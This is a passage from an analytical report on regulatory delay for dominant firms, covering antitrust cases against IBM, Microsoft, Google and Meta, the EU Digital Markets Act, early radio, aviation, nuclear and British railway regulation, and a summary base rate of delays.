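| Date | Overhead wires, New York | Local monopoly, Chicago | Holding companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Does not apply | 1907 | By 1929 |
| Awareness | By 1884 | By 1907 | 1928 |
| First law | 1884 | 1913 | 1935 |
| Effective | 1889 | 1913 to 1916 | 1938 |
| Total delay | 5 years from the first law | 6 to 9 years | At least 9 years |

Chicago's dominance date is the year Insull merged his two electric companies into Commonwealth Edison. That date is disputable because about 45 firms still had the legal right to sell electricity in the city, though few could have challenged him. The effective date is a range because Illinois created its commission in 1913, and Lyon and Wilson allow three years for a commission to take effect. The commission counts as regulation even if it mainly served the companies.

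Most holding companies began to comply with the law in 1938. The delay was at least 17 years if measured to 1946, when the Supreme Court settled the SEC's power to break them up.

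## How long have computing and internet firms held off regulators?

Google had dominated American search for about 17 years before a court order began to restrict its contracts in February 2026. Both sides are appealing. Microsoft had been dominant for about 11 years before it faced comparable limits. The government dropped its case against IBM, and Meta won its case in 2025. American courts have not broken up any of these companies. The European Union moved faster once it stopped relying on individual cases. Its general rules for the largest platforms became binding a little over three years after the European Commission proposed them.

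| Case | Inquiry | Suit or charges | Ruling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | About 1967 | 1969 | None | Government dropped the suit in 1982 |
| Microsoft, US | 1990 | 1998 | 2000, partly upheld in 2001 | Settlement in 2001 |
| Google Shopping, EU | 2010 | 2015 | 2017 | Fine and order in 2017, final appeal lost in 2024 |
| Google search, US | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 | Remedies ruling in 2025, in force from 2026, appeals pending |
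| Google advertising, US | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 | Remedies ruling in September 2026, judgment unsigned in early October |
| Meta, US | 2019 | 2020 | 2025, for Meta | None |

### IBM outlasts the government

In the 1960s IBM supplied about 70 percent of America's mainframes, the large computers that companies used for payrolls and records. It charged a single price for the machine, software, training and repairs. A company that sold only software therefore had to compete with programs that IBM's customers had already paid for.

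The Justice Department sued IBM on 17 January 1969, three days before Richard Nixon became president. The trial did not begin until 1975, lasted about 700 court days and produced more than 100,000 pages of transcript. The legal scholar Robert Bork called the case the Antitrust Division's Vietnam. In January 1982 the division's new head, William Baxter, dropped it as "without merit" on the day he announced the settlement that broke up AT&T. By then smaller computers accounted for much of the market's growth, and IBM had just introduced a personal computer that other companies would soon copy.

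The lawsuit may still have restrained IBM. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for most software and services, which gave independent software companies a market. IBM had already been studying the change, partly because its software was becoming expensive to write, so the suit probably sped up the decision more than it caused it.

The evidence from the personal computer is weaker. IBM let Microsoft keep the right to sell the machine's operating system to other manufacturers. The legal scholar Tim Wu attributes IBM's restraint in this period partly to years of antitrust pressure. But IBM was also in a hurry, and buying parts and software from other companies let it finish the computer in about a year.

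### Microsoft keeps Windows

That operating system made Microsoft the next target. Throughout the 1990s, Microsoft held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began an inquiry in 1990 but deadlocked twice in 1993 over whether to act. The Justice Department took over and negotiated a consent decree, which a court approved in 1995.

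The decree banned "per-processor" licences, under which a computer maker paid Microsoft for every machine it shipped, whatever operating system the machine ran. Suppose a manufacturer ships 1,000 computers, pays Microsoft $15 for each, and wants to put a rival's $10 system on 100 of them. Normally the switch would save $500. Under a per-processor licence, the manufacturer still owes Microsoft $15,000, so the switch costs an extra $1,000.

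The decree ended these licences, but Microsoft's main competitor in that market had already faded. Netscape's web browser was the next threat, because if programs could run inside a browser, customers would have less reason to care whether their computers ran Windows. Microsoft built its own browser into Windows and used contracts to discourage computer makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape.

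The Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft in May 1998. A judge ordered the company's break-up in June 2000. A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but threw out the break-up, partly because the judge had not held a proper hearing on remedies. The government settled in November 2001. The settlement required Microsoft to let computer makers promote competing browsers and to give other companies technical information their software needed to work with Windows. The court supervised these terms until 2011.

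The settlement came too late for Netscape, which had already lost most of its users, and Windows kept more than 90 percent of the personal computer market for years. The case may have helped companies in newer markets. In the early 2000s most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser, and Microsoft could have made Google harder to reach. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted the company and that Windows would otherwise have beaten Android on phones. Gates had an interest in blaming the lawsuit for Microsoft's failure in phones, but his account fits the company's caution after the trial. The suit seems to have limited how Microsoft used its monopoly without doing much to reduce it.

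### Congress protects online services

While the Microsoft inquiries continued, Congress decided to leave the internet largely alone. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened telephone markets to competition and replaced the court decrees that had governed AT&T and the regional Bell companies. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30* (Jamison, 2026), a collection of opposing assessments of the law, Adam Thierer notes that most of its rules applied to older industries such as wired telephones and cable television. The Act classed online services as "information services", which did not have the common-carrier duties of telephone companies.

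Section 230, part of the same Act, dealt with online services' liability for what their users post. In 1991 a New York court had held that the online service CompuServe was not liable for statements it had not reviewed. In 1995 another New York court held that Prodigy, a competitor of CompuServe, could be liable because it removed offensive messages. Together, the rulings meant that a service increased its legal risk by trying to control abuse.

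Section 230 removed this risk in two ways. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher of material someone else supplied, and a service may remove material in good faith without losing its protection. For example, if a user falsely accuses a restaurant of poisoning customers, the owner can sue the user but generally not the website, even if the website ignored a complaint. The owner could sue a newspaper that printed the same accusation in a reader's letter. The protection does not cover federal crimes or copyright, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

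Reed Hundt, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission when the Act passed, writes in the same volume that policymakers underestimated its long-term consequences. He thinks the immunity let harmful behaviour spread, and that antitrust enforcers failed to foresee how large the platforms would become. Thierer credits the same restraint with the growth of online business. Jamison adds that a company can grow enormous because customers choose it, and that regulators should not prevent such growth unless government favours contributed to it.

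These arguments concern two different problems. Section 230 delayed public control over harmful content, but it gave nobody immunity from antitrust law. Congress passed it in 1996, two years before Google was founded and when there was no dominant internet platform to regulate, so the delay in regulating Google cannot be counted from that date.

### When the public turned against the platforms

Google handled about 80 percent of American searches by 2009. Smaller websites had begun to complain that it favoured its own services, and the FTC began investigating in 2011. In January 2013 the FTC closed the main part of the inquiry without suing and accepted some voluntary changes from Google.

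In 2015, 71 percent of Americans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country, according to surveys by the Pew Research Center. By 2019 the share had fallen to 50 percent. In 2018 about half wanted more regulation of these companies. Congress questioned lawyers from Facebook, Google and Twitter in late 2017 about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in April 2018 after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on tens of millions of users.

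Those hearings were mostly about privacy and elections. Market power became the main subject in June 2019, when a House subcommittee began an antitrust investigation. In July 2020 it questioned the heads of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google together, and in October its staff recommended new laws. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that the subcommittee counted more than 260 acquisitions by Google between 2001 and 2020.

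Falling prices had weakened public pressure against Standard Oil, and many internet services were free to users. This also made antitrust cases harder, because since the late 1970s American courts had increasingly judged monopolies by their effect on prices and output, an approach associated with economists and lawyers at the University of Chicago. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, argued in an influential 2017 article that this approach missed the dangers of concentrated power and of prices set low to destroy competitors.

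In *Hunting the Big Five*, Langlois (2018) replied that critics still had to explain how a free and constantly improving service harmed anyone. He also disputed Khan's history, because early supporters of antitrust had complained about both high prices and harm to small competitors, sometimes in the same speech. The later Google cases partly addressed his first objection by examining the prices that advertisers and publishers paid.

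### Google in Europe: 14 years for one shopping box

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened its inquiry into Google in November 2010. One complaint concerned product searches, where Google displayed its own price-comparison results in a prominent box and pushed rival comparison sites far down the page. This practice is called self-preferencing.

The European Commission spent years negotiating with Google over voluntary changes, then abandoned the talks and issued formal charges in 2015. In June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival comparison services the same as its own. That September Google began letting rivals bid for places in its shopping box. The EU's highest court rejected Google's last appeal in September 2024.

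The appeals did not postpone the change, so it took effect in 2017, nine years after the Commission says Google became dominant in most of Europe. But competitors complained that paying for places in the box still left Google in control. The order also covered only shopping, so the Commission needed separate cases for Google's contracts on Android phones and for its advertising businesses. One of these cases failed in 2024, when a court annulled a €1.49 billion fine over search advertisements on other companies' websites.

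### The American search case

The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020 over payments that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Vaheesan estimates that Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally used such contracts to keep its monopoly.

In September 2025, Mehta rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser, writing that the plaintiffs had "overreached" because Google had not used Chrome to impose any illegal restraint, according to Fortune (2025). He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but Google could still pay to be the default search engine. *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, a critical commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued that this left the conduct at the centre of the case largely untouched.

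Suppose a small search engine can earn $5 for each user a phone maker sends it, while Google can earn $20. The phone maker may now accept offers from both companies, but Google can bid up to $20 per user for the default position, which the small company cannot match. The shared data is meant to improve the small company's results until it can earn enough to make a competitive offer.

The order took effect on 3 February 2026. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that in May Google still did not have to share any data. The five-member technical committee had not settled the licence terms or privacy safeguards, and nobody had decided which companies counted as competitors. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that later in the year Google accused the government of asking for more than the court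 had intended.

Google filed its appeal in January, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed theirs on the day the order took effect. The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and bar Google from sharing search revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. The Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, was still marked as having no date for oral argument.

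### The advertising case

The second American case concerned the software that websites use to sell advertising space. A publisher such as a newspaper uses an ad server to choose the advertisement for each space, and an exchange runs the auction among advertisers. Google owned the leading exchange, AdX, and the leading ad server, DFP, which had 91 percent of the ad server market. Publishers had to use DFP to get full access to the advertisers on AdX.

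Owning both also let Google favour its exchange. Under a practice called "Last Look", AdX could see the best competing offer before it bid. Suppose a rival exchange offered $2.00 for a space and an advertiser on AdX would pay up to $3.00. AdX could win with $2.01. Without Last Look, it might have bid $2.50 to be safe, and the publisher would have earned 49 cents more.

The government sued in January 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised both markets. On 2 September 2026 she refused to order the sale of AdX or parts of DFP. Divestiture was "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. According to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), she reasoned that a sale would be complicated, that the plaintiffs had not found a committed buyer, and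 that requirements to share data and connect with competitors could achieve the same result.

Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets several exchanges compete for the same ad space. It must also stop its main advertising tool from favouring its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) calls this substantial relief and notes that Google's executives offered new concessions while testifying. Montoya is less impressed, because neither side had strongly opposed most of these measures. The order will last six years, not the 15 the government wanted.

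The parties disagree even on the start date. On 2 October they submitted a 41-page draft judgment with competing versions of many clauses. The government wants AdX open to rivals in six months, while Google wants 12, or up to 24 for publishers outside the United States (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October. Her opinion allows 15 months to carry out the remedies, so many of the changes may not reach publishers until 2027 or 2028.

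### Meta wins because the market moved

The FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, in December 2020. It argued that Facebook had bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate competitors, and it wanted both sold. The FTC had reviewed the Instagram purchase at the time and let it proceed.

The FTC defined the market as "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, which left Meta with few competitors. Judge James Boasberg rejected that definition in November 2025. By then Americans spent only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest on videos and other material similar to what TikTok and YouTube offered. With those two companies included in the market, the FTC could not prove that Meta still had a monopoly.

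The timing mattered because Boasberg required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the ruling. Meta could therefore win in 2025 even if it had held a monopoly in 2014 or 2020. The FTC appealed in January 2026. In September, Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies had failed, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

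Some technology cases take no longer than older ones. The advertising case against Google went from suit to remedy ruling in under four years, and the search case took just under five, about the same as the case against Standard Oil. But technology markets can change more during a case. Oil refineries did much the same work in 1911 as in 1906, while TikTok became a major competitor to Meta within a few years. Enforcers also waited a long time before suing. Google had been dominant for 11 years when they filed the search case in October 2020.

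### Did generative AI save Google?

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case". At the 2023 liability trial, no witness described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the 2025 remedies hearing, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information they would once have looked up with a search engine.

Mehta still considered Google dominant. He wrote in his 2025 opinion that no existing competitor had taken market share from it and no new one had entered. But AI changed his prediction of what would happen next. He wrote that chatbots "may yet prove to be game changers", which Bloomberg Law's *Google Saved From Breakup in Antitrust Case by AI Threat* (2025) interprets as a reason to let the market work. AI also broadened the order, whose limits on contracts cover Google's AI apps as well as its search engine.

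Competition from AI companies probably influenced Mehta's decision on the payments more than his decision on Chrome. He declined to ban the payments partly because a ban would hurt Apple and other partners and partly because AI companies were already challenging Google. He had a separate reason not to make Google sell Chrome, which had not been part of the illegal conduct.

Brinkema also wrote that AI could "threaten the stability and growth" of the website advertising at issue, though she accepted that it had affected this market less than it had affected search. She had several other reasons to refuse a break-up, so AI was probably not the deciding factor.

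Montoya thinks events have already proved Mehta wrong. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained 45 percent in value, or about $1.3 trillion, in the year after his ruling, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). The gain is weak evidence about competition in search, because investors were also betting on Google's own AI products. But it suggests they expected neither chatbots nor the court order to harm the company much.

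### The EU replaces cases with rules

The European Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, after a decade of investigating Google. The Act lists what the largest platforms must and must not do, so the Commission no longer has to define a market and prove harm in each case.

It applies to "gatekeepers" that run certain services, including search engines, app stores, social networks, browsers and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three tests:

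| Test | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Size | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Reach | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Lasting position | Enough users of both kinds in each of the last three years |

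A company can challenge the presumption. Apple persuaded the Commission not to include its iMessage service, but TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost its challenge in the EU's General Court in 2024. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a company that does not meet the thresholds.

In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, which had to comply with their new duties by 7 March 2024. Many of these duties turned the subject of an earlier case into a general rule. Gatekeepers may not favour their own services in rankings, as Google had done with its shopping service. Apple must allow other app stores on the iPhone, and phone owners must be able to choose their browser. The companies also need users' consent before combining personal data from different services.

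Fines under the EU's Digital Markets Act can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20 percent for repeated violations. The European Commission issued the first fines in April 2025, 13 months after companies had to start complying. It fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying for a subscription and accepting personalised advertising. Both fines were far below the maximum, and both companies appealed. But Apple changed its terms for developers that June, and Meta agreed that from January 2026 it would offer EU users an option that uses less of their personal data.

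The effects on competition are harder to measure. The small browser company Aloha reported that its EU users rose by 250 percent in March 2024, when Apple introduced a new browser choice screen, but a small company can grow that quickly without taking much business from a large one. After Google changed its hotel results to comply, the hotel software company Mirai reported about 30 percent fewer clicks to hotels' own booking pages, which suggests some traffic moved to large booking sites. A study commissioned by Apple found that most developers did not cut their prices when they paid Apple lower commissions. All three findings come from companies with a stake in the results, but they suggest that the Act has changed what the platforms do more clearly than it has helped consumers.

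In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16 to 6 for a similar bill against self-preferencing, but the full Senate never voted on it.

### Dates for computing and the internet

| Date | Microsoft, US | Google search, US | Google search, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | About 1990 | 2009 | 2008 |
| Awareness | 1990 | 2011 | 2010 |
| First law | 1890 | 1890 | General competition law, then the 2022 Act |
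| Effective | 2001 | 2026, under appeal | 2017 for shopping, 2024 for general rules |
| Total delay | About 11 years | At least 17 years | 9 or 16 years |

The 1995 decree ended Microsoft's per-processor licences, and counting it would reduce the delay in regulating Microsoft to five years. The later date is better because the 1995 decree barely affected the monopoly. The American awareness date for Google is the start of the FTC inquiry, although broad public demand for control came closer to 2017.

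The American search date is provisional because the appeals court could still overturn the order. The advertising case has no effective date yet. IBM is a censored case because new kinds of computer weakened its position before any order in the 1969 suit bound it. Meta is harder to classify, since competition had ended any monopoly by 2025 if Judge Boasberg was right, but the wait continues if the FTC wins its appeal.

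## Which technologies were regulated quickly?

Governments brought four technologies under national law much sooner than oil refining or internet search. Congress created a radio commission about seven years after commercial broadcasting began. It passed an aviation law three days before one of the first American airlines started regular passenger flights, and it put nuclear technology under government control a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The British Parliament passed a general railway law ten years after the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened.

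These laws dealt mostly with safety and licensing. Governments usually took much longer to control prices or the power of large firms, and the British government never used the main powers over railway fares that Parliament gave it in 1844.

### Radio stations that drowned one another out

From 1912, before radio broadcasting began, anyone running a transmitter in the United States needed a licence from the secretary of commerce. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress wrote the law with wireless telegraphy in mind and gave the secretary too little power to refuse applicants. In 1923 an appeals court ruled that he had to license anyone who met the statute's requirements.

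The secretary, Herbert Hoover, went on assigning frequencies and hours. He gave a Chicago station owned by the radio maker Zenith two hours a week, and in December 1925 the station began broadcasting at other times on another frequency. A federal court ruled for Zenith in 1926. Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc. 286 F. 1003 (1923)*, a set of case summaries, explains that the law gave Hoover no power to choose between stations that wanted the same hours.

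Suppose a city has ten usable frequencies and twelve stations. Eight stations have a frequency each, and the other four share the remaining two by broadcasting on alternate evenings. After the ruling, all four could broadcast every evening, and their listeners would hear two programmes at once. A station that went off the air to prevent this would lose its audience to the one that stayed on, so the stations could not easily solve the problem themselves.

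Manufacturers, station operators, network executives and listeners all demanded action, according to Macmillan's *The Radio Act of 1927*. The Radio Act became law on 23 February 1927. It created a Federal Radio Commission that could refuse licences, and it established that stations did not own their frequencies. The commission's first report, quoted in the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*, dated the start of the worst confusion to July 1926, less than eight months before the Act.

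Congress acted quickly only after the system collapsed. The 1923 ruling had exposed the gap in the law almost four years before Congress acted. Kirkpatrick writes that the standard history of radio, in which Congress "dithered" through the 1920s, leaves out local and regional policymaking. The new commission also started slowly. *The Davis Amendment and The Federal Radio Act of 1927* notes that Congress gave it no resources and that it lost two members in its first year. The commission did not move most stations to new frequencies until November 1928.

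The Act did little about the broadcasting networks. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) had launched the first permanent one in November 1926. Federal regulators issued rules against the networks' restrictive contracts with local stations in 1941, and NBC sold one of its two networks in 1943, after the Supreme Court upheld the rules. The sale came 17 years after the 1926 launch, about as long as Google's search business went without a comparable order.

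### Airlines that wanted rules

Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate, but airlines had good reasons to want federal rules. The public distrusted flying, airlines could not get liability insurance, and the country had almost no airports or airways. Government licences for pilots and aircraft would reassure passengers, and government beacons would let airlines fly at night.

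Even so, several bills failed. Manufacturers distrusted one another, defenders of states' rights opposed federal control, and many politicians suspected an "aviation trust" of wasting public money during the First World War. By 1925 the United States was one of the few countries without a national policy on civil aviation.

Two events that year broke the deadlock. Congress gave airmail routes to private contractors, which drew large investors into the business. Then, after a naval airship crashed, General Billy Mitchell publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. His allies in Congress wanted a single department for military and civil aviation, which President Coolidge thought unnecessary and expensive. Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow, an old friend, to propose something more modest. The board heard 99 witnesses and published its report just over a month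 after it first met.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. Three days later, Western Air Express began carrying passengers between Los Angeles and Salt Lake City, according to RealClearHistory's *FAA Chronological History, From 1926-96* (2020). The Act made the secretary of commerce responsible for promoting aviation as well as for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had drafted much of the House version, became the first regulator, and his first rules took effect at the end of the year.

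Airlines were regulated quickly. Regulation came in 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, but for most of that time there were hardly any airlines to regulate.

Aviation is also the only one of the four cases where the government acted fairly quickly against large companies. The main aviation groups formed around 1929, and in 1934, after a scandal over airmail contracts, Congress made them separate their airlines from their aircraft factories. The government had unusual leverage because the airlines depended on its mail contracts. Federal control of fares and routes followed in 1938 and protected the existing airlines by making it hard for new ones to enter.

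### Nuclear power and its promoter

Nuclear technology was easier to control because the U.S. government had created it during the war, so no private company had to give up a nuclear business in 1946. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Congress acknowledged in the Act that the effects of civilian nuclear power "cannot now be determined", and it expected to revise the law later. Control was also easier because it could focus on scarce physical materials. Vermeer (2024) finds in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern.

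In 1954, Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. It feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would take the lead, so it told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage the industry as well as protect the public from it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how these duties came into conflict within two years.

In January 1956 a group of electric companies applied to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to build an advanced type of reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC refused to give the report to the governor of Michigan. Before the AEC had decided whether to allow construction, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the groundbreaking.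 In August the AEC granted a conditional permit by three votes to one.

Congressional staff considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because a separate regulator would struggle to find qualified people. Congress instead attached some reforms to an insurance law. Nuclear companies wanted government insurance because private insurers would cover only $60 million of damage per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago without it. The 1957 law provided another $500 million of cover and required the AEC to publish the safety panel's reports and hold public hearings on every reactor.

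The conflict returned as reactors grew larger. If a pipe broke and the reactor lost its cooling water, an emergency system was supposed to flood the core before it melted. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested the idea on an electrically heated model nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90 percent of it escaped through the break without reaching the core.

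The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the test did not prove that the emergency systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It had also been diverting money from safety research on existing reactors to develop the advanced type of reactor it had approved near Detroit. When the results came out, they supported critics who thought the AEC cared more about building reactors than about making them safe.

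Congress finally split the AEC in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Public distrust was one reason for the split. Another was that President Nixon had asked for a new agency after the Arab oil embargo, partly in the hope of licensing reactors faster.

The separation, which created an agency with no duty to promote the industry, came about 20 years after the 1954 Act, but the first effective rules came quickly. The AEC's radiation limits took effect in 1957. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactivity allowed in liquids and less than 1 percent of that allowed in gases. Walker was the NRC's historian, which may make him generous to its predecessor, but he gives enough embarrassing detail to be credible.

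### Britain's unused power over railway fares

Parliament had to approve each new British railway in a separate Act because the company needed legal power to take land. The early Acts capped the toll for using the track but not the charge for carrying passengers or goods. Parliament expected many carriers to run their own trains on the same line, much as coaches shared a toll road.

In 1836 James Morrison, a member of Parliament, warned that the first railway on a route would have a lasting monopoly, and he proposed that Parliament keep the right to revise its charges. Parliament did not adopt the idea. Traders petitioned against the London and Birmingham Railway in 1839, and the committee that investigated found that competing trains could not get water for their engines or use the stations. The committee also thought that safety required a single manager for each line. *Railway regulation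 in 19th Century Britain* (Bailey, 2003) traces the laws that followed.

An Act of 1840 let the Board of Trade, a British government department, inspect new railway lines before they opened. The department's new railway office had a staff of three. Ministers had wanted full access to the railway companies' accounts, but after criticism in Parliament they settled for figures on traffic and accidents.

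In 1842 the office looked into a complaint from a Mr Langford, who paid two shillings to travel between Ponders End and London. Separate tickets for the two halves of the journey would have cost one shilling and eight pence. The company agreed to make the fares consistent but said it had already decided to do so.

William Gladstone, then in charge of the Board of Trade, wanted stronger powers. The UK Parliament's *Railway Regulation Act 1844* gave the government two powers over lines approved from that year on, each available only after 21 years. If a line's profits averaged at least 10 percent of its share capital over three years, the Treasury could cut its charges. The Treasury could also buy any of these lines for 25 times its annual profit, compared with the 20 times that Parliament later paid the telegraph companies.

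Both options would have been expensive. Suppose a line has £1 million of share capital and earns £120,000 a year. The Treasury could cut charges to bring the profit down to £100,000, but it would have to guarantee that amount. If the profit then fell to £80,000, taxpayers would owe the shareholders £20,000 a year. Buying the line while it still earned £120,000 a year would cost £3 million.

The government never used either power. The Act exempted every line approved before 1844, including the main routes already open, and the Treasury could not act until Parliament passed another law. The first lines became eligible in 1866, when railways were earning only about 4 percent on average. A royal commission reported in 1867 that many routes combined old and new sections, so the government could not buy them whole. The companies' accounts were also too inconsistent to show which lines earned 10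 percent, although the Act had required proper accounts for the last three years of the waiting period.

Gladstone's original bill had been stronger, but the railway companies fought it and his cabinet gave him little support. The prime minister, Robert Peel, argued that shareholders had invested in reliance on earlier Acts and that Parliament should not change those terms. American railroads made a similar argument about their charters. Many members of Parliament were railway directors, and Gladstone's father owned a large amount of railway stock.

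One price rule in the 1844 Act did work. New companies, and old ones that asked Parliament for further powers, had to run at least one cheap train each way every weekday. The train had to have seats and shelter from the weather, average at least 12 miles an hour and cost no more than a penny a mile. By 1857 the average third-class fare in England was 0.87 pence a mile, only 4 percent more than in France. First-class fares, which the rule did not cover, were 30 percent higher than in France. This suggests that the limit helped poorer passengers, though the first-class gap may also reflect better carriages in England.

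Between 1850 and 1875, two of the largest companies absorbed 52 others, although a parliamentary committee had recommended discouraging mergers. Parliament did not impose a general revision of maximum freight charges until the early 1890s, half a century after the traders' petition.

### What the quick cases had in common

| Case | Starting point | Safety or licensing rules | Control of prices or market power |
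|---|---|---|---|
| American radio | Commercial broadcasting, 1920 | 1927 to 1928 | 1941 to 1943 |
| American aviation | Regular passenger airlines, about 1926 | 1926 | 1934 to 1938 |
| American nuclear power | Private industry allowed, 1954 | 1957, independent regulator in 1975 | State commissions already regulated electricity prices |
| British railways | Liverpool and Manchester line, 1830 | 1840 | 1844 for cheap trains, early 1890s for freight |

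In all four cases the companies needed something only the government could provide. Radio stations needed protection from interference, airlines needed mail contracts and airways, nuclear companies needed fuel and insurance, and railways needed the right to take land. The government could attach conditions to its help. Standard Oil and Google could grow without asking for comparable help.

The danger was also easy to recognise. Anyone with a radio could hear the interference, and the danger of a plane crash or an atomic bomb was even more obvious. New York's overhead electric wires had prompted quick action for the same reason. The harm from an unfair freight rate or an exclusive contract is harder to see, and the company can dispute it for years.

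Radio and aviation were also easier to regulate because much of the industry wanted the law and no dominant company stood to lose from it. British railways fit this pattern least. By 1844 the leading companies were already paying dividends of 6 to 10 percent and had allies throughout Parliament. They accepted inspections and a daily cheap train but made sure the government could not easily limit their profits.

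## What base rate do the cases give?

In the 14 cases where governments brought a dominant firm under effective control, the median delay was nine years and the longest was 53. In four more cases, governments had not done so by the time the count ended. Together, the 18 cases give a rate of about 4 percent a year, or roughly a one in five chance of effective regulation within five years of dominance. Because the sample is small and uneven, a reasonable range for that five-year chance is 10 to 35 percent.

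### The cases side by side

The table lists the recognition, legislative and enforcement delays in that order. A plus sign marks a delay that has not ended. Where the evidence points only to a decade, the table uses a year near the middle of that decade, such as 1965 for IBM's dominance.

| Case | Dominance | Awareness | First law | Effective | Three delays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
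| Railroads, Illinois | 1870 | 1865 | 1869 | 1873 | −5, 4, 4 | 3 |
| Railroads, US federal | 1870 | 1870 | 1887 | 1906 | 0, 17, 19 | 36 |
| Railway freight, Britain | 1839 | 1839 | 1844 | 1892 | 0, 5, 48 | 53 |
| Standard Oil | 1879 | 1879 | 1890 | 1911 | 0, 11, 21 | 32 |
| Telegraph, Britain | 1865 | 1856 | 1868 | 1870 | −9, 12, 2 | 5 |
| Telegraph, US | 1866 | 1866 | 1866 | None by 1910 | 0, 0, 44+ | 44+ |
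| First Bell monopoly | 1879 | 1879 | 1879 | None by 1894 | 0, 0, 15+ | 15+ |
| Gas, Chicago | 1897 | 1897 | 1900 | 1906 | 0, 3, 6 | 9 |
| Telephone, local | 1907 | 1907 | 1907 | 1913 | 0, 0, 6 | 6 |
| Telephone, interstate | 1907 | 1910 | 1910 | 1934 | 3, 0, 24 | 27 |
| Electricity, Chicago | 1907 | 1907 | 1913 | 1913 | 0, 6, 0 | 6 |
| Electricity holding companies | 1929 | 1928 | 1935 | 1938 | −1, 7, 3 | 9 |
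| Radio networks, US | 1926 | Unclear | Unclear | 1943 | Unclear | 17 |
| Airline groups, US | 1929 | Unclear | 1934 | 1934 | 5 before the law, 0 after | 5 |
| IBM | 1965 | 1967 | Already in force | None by 1982 | 2, then 15+ | 17+ |
| Microsoft, US | 1990 | 1990 | Already in force | 2001 | 0, then 11 | 11 |
| Google search, US | 2009 | 2011 | Already in force | Under appeal in 2026 | 2, then 15+ | 17+ |
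| Google search, EU | 2008 | 2010 | Already in force | 2017 | 2, then 7 | 9 |

The first law for the first Bell monopoly is dated early because Connecticut and Missouri already regulated telephone companies in 1879, according to *Monopolization*, a chapter on antitrust law. The wait for regulation of the radio networks is counted from the launch of the first permanent network, which probably makes it a little too long.

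| Delay | Cases | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 16 | 0 years | −9 to 3 |
| Legislative | 12 | 4.5 years | 0 to 17 |
| Enforcement | 11 finished | 6 years | 0 to 48 |
| Total | 14 finished | 9 years | 3 to 53 |

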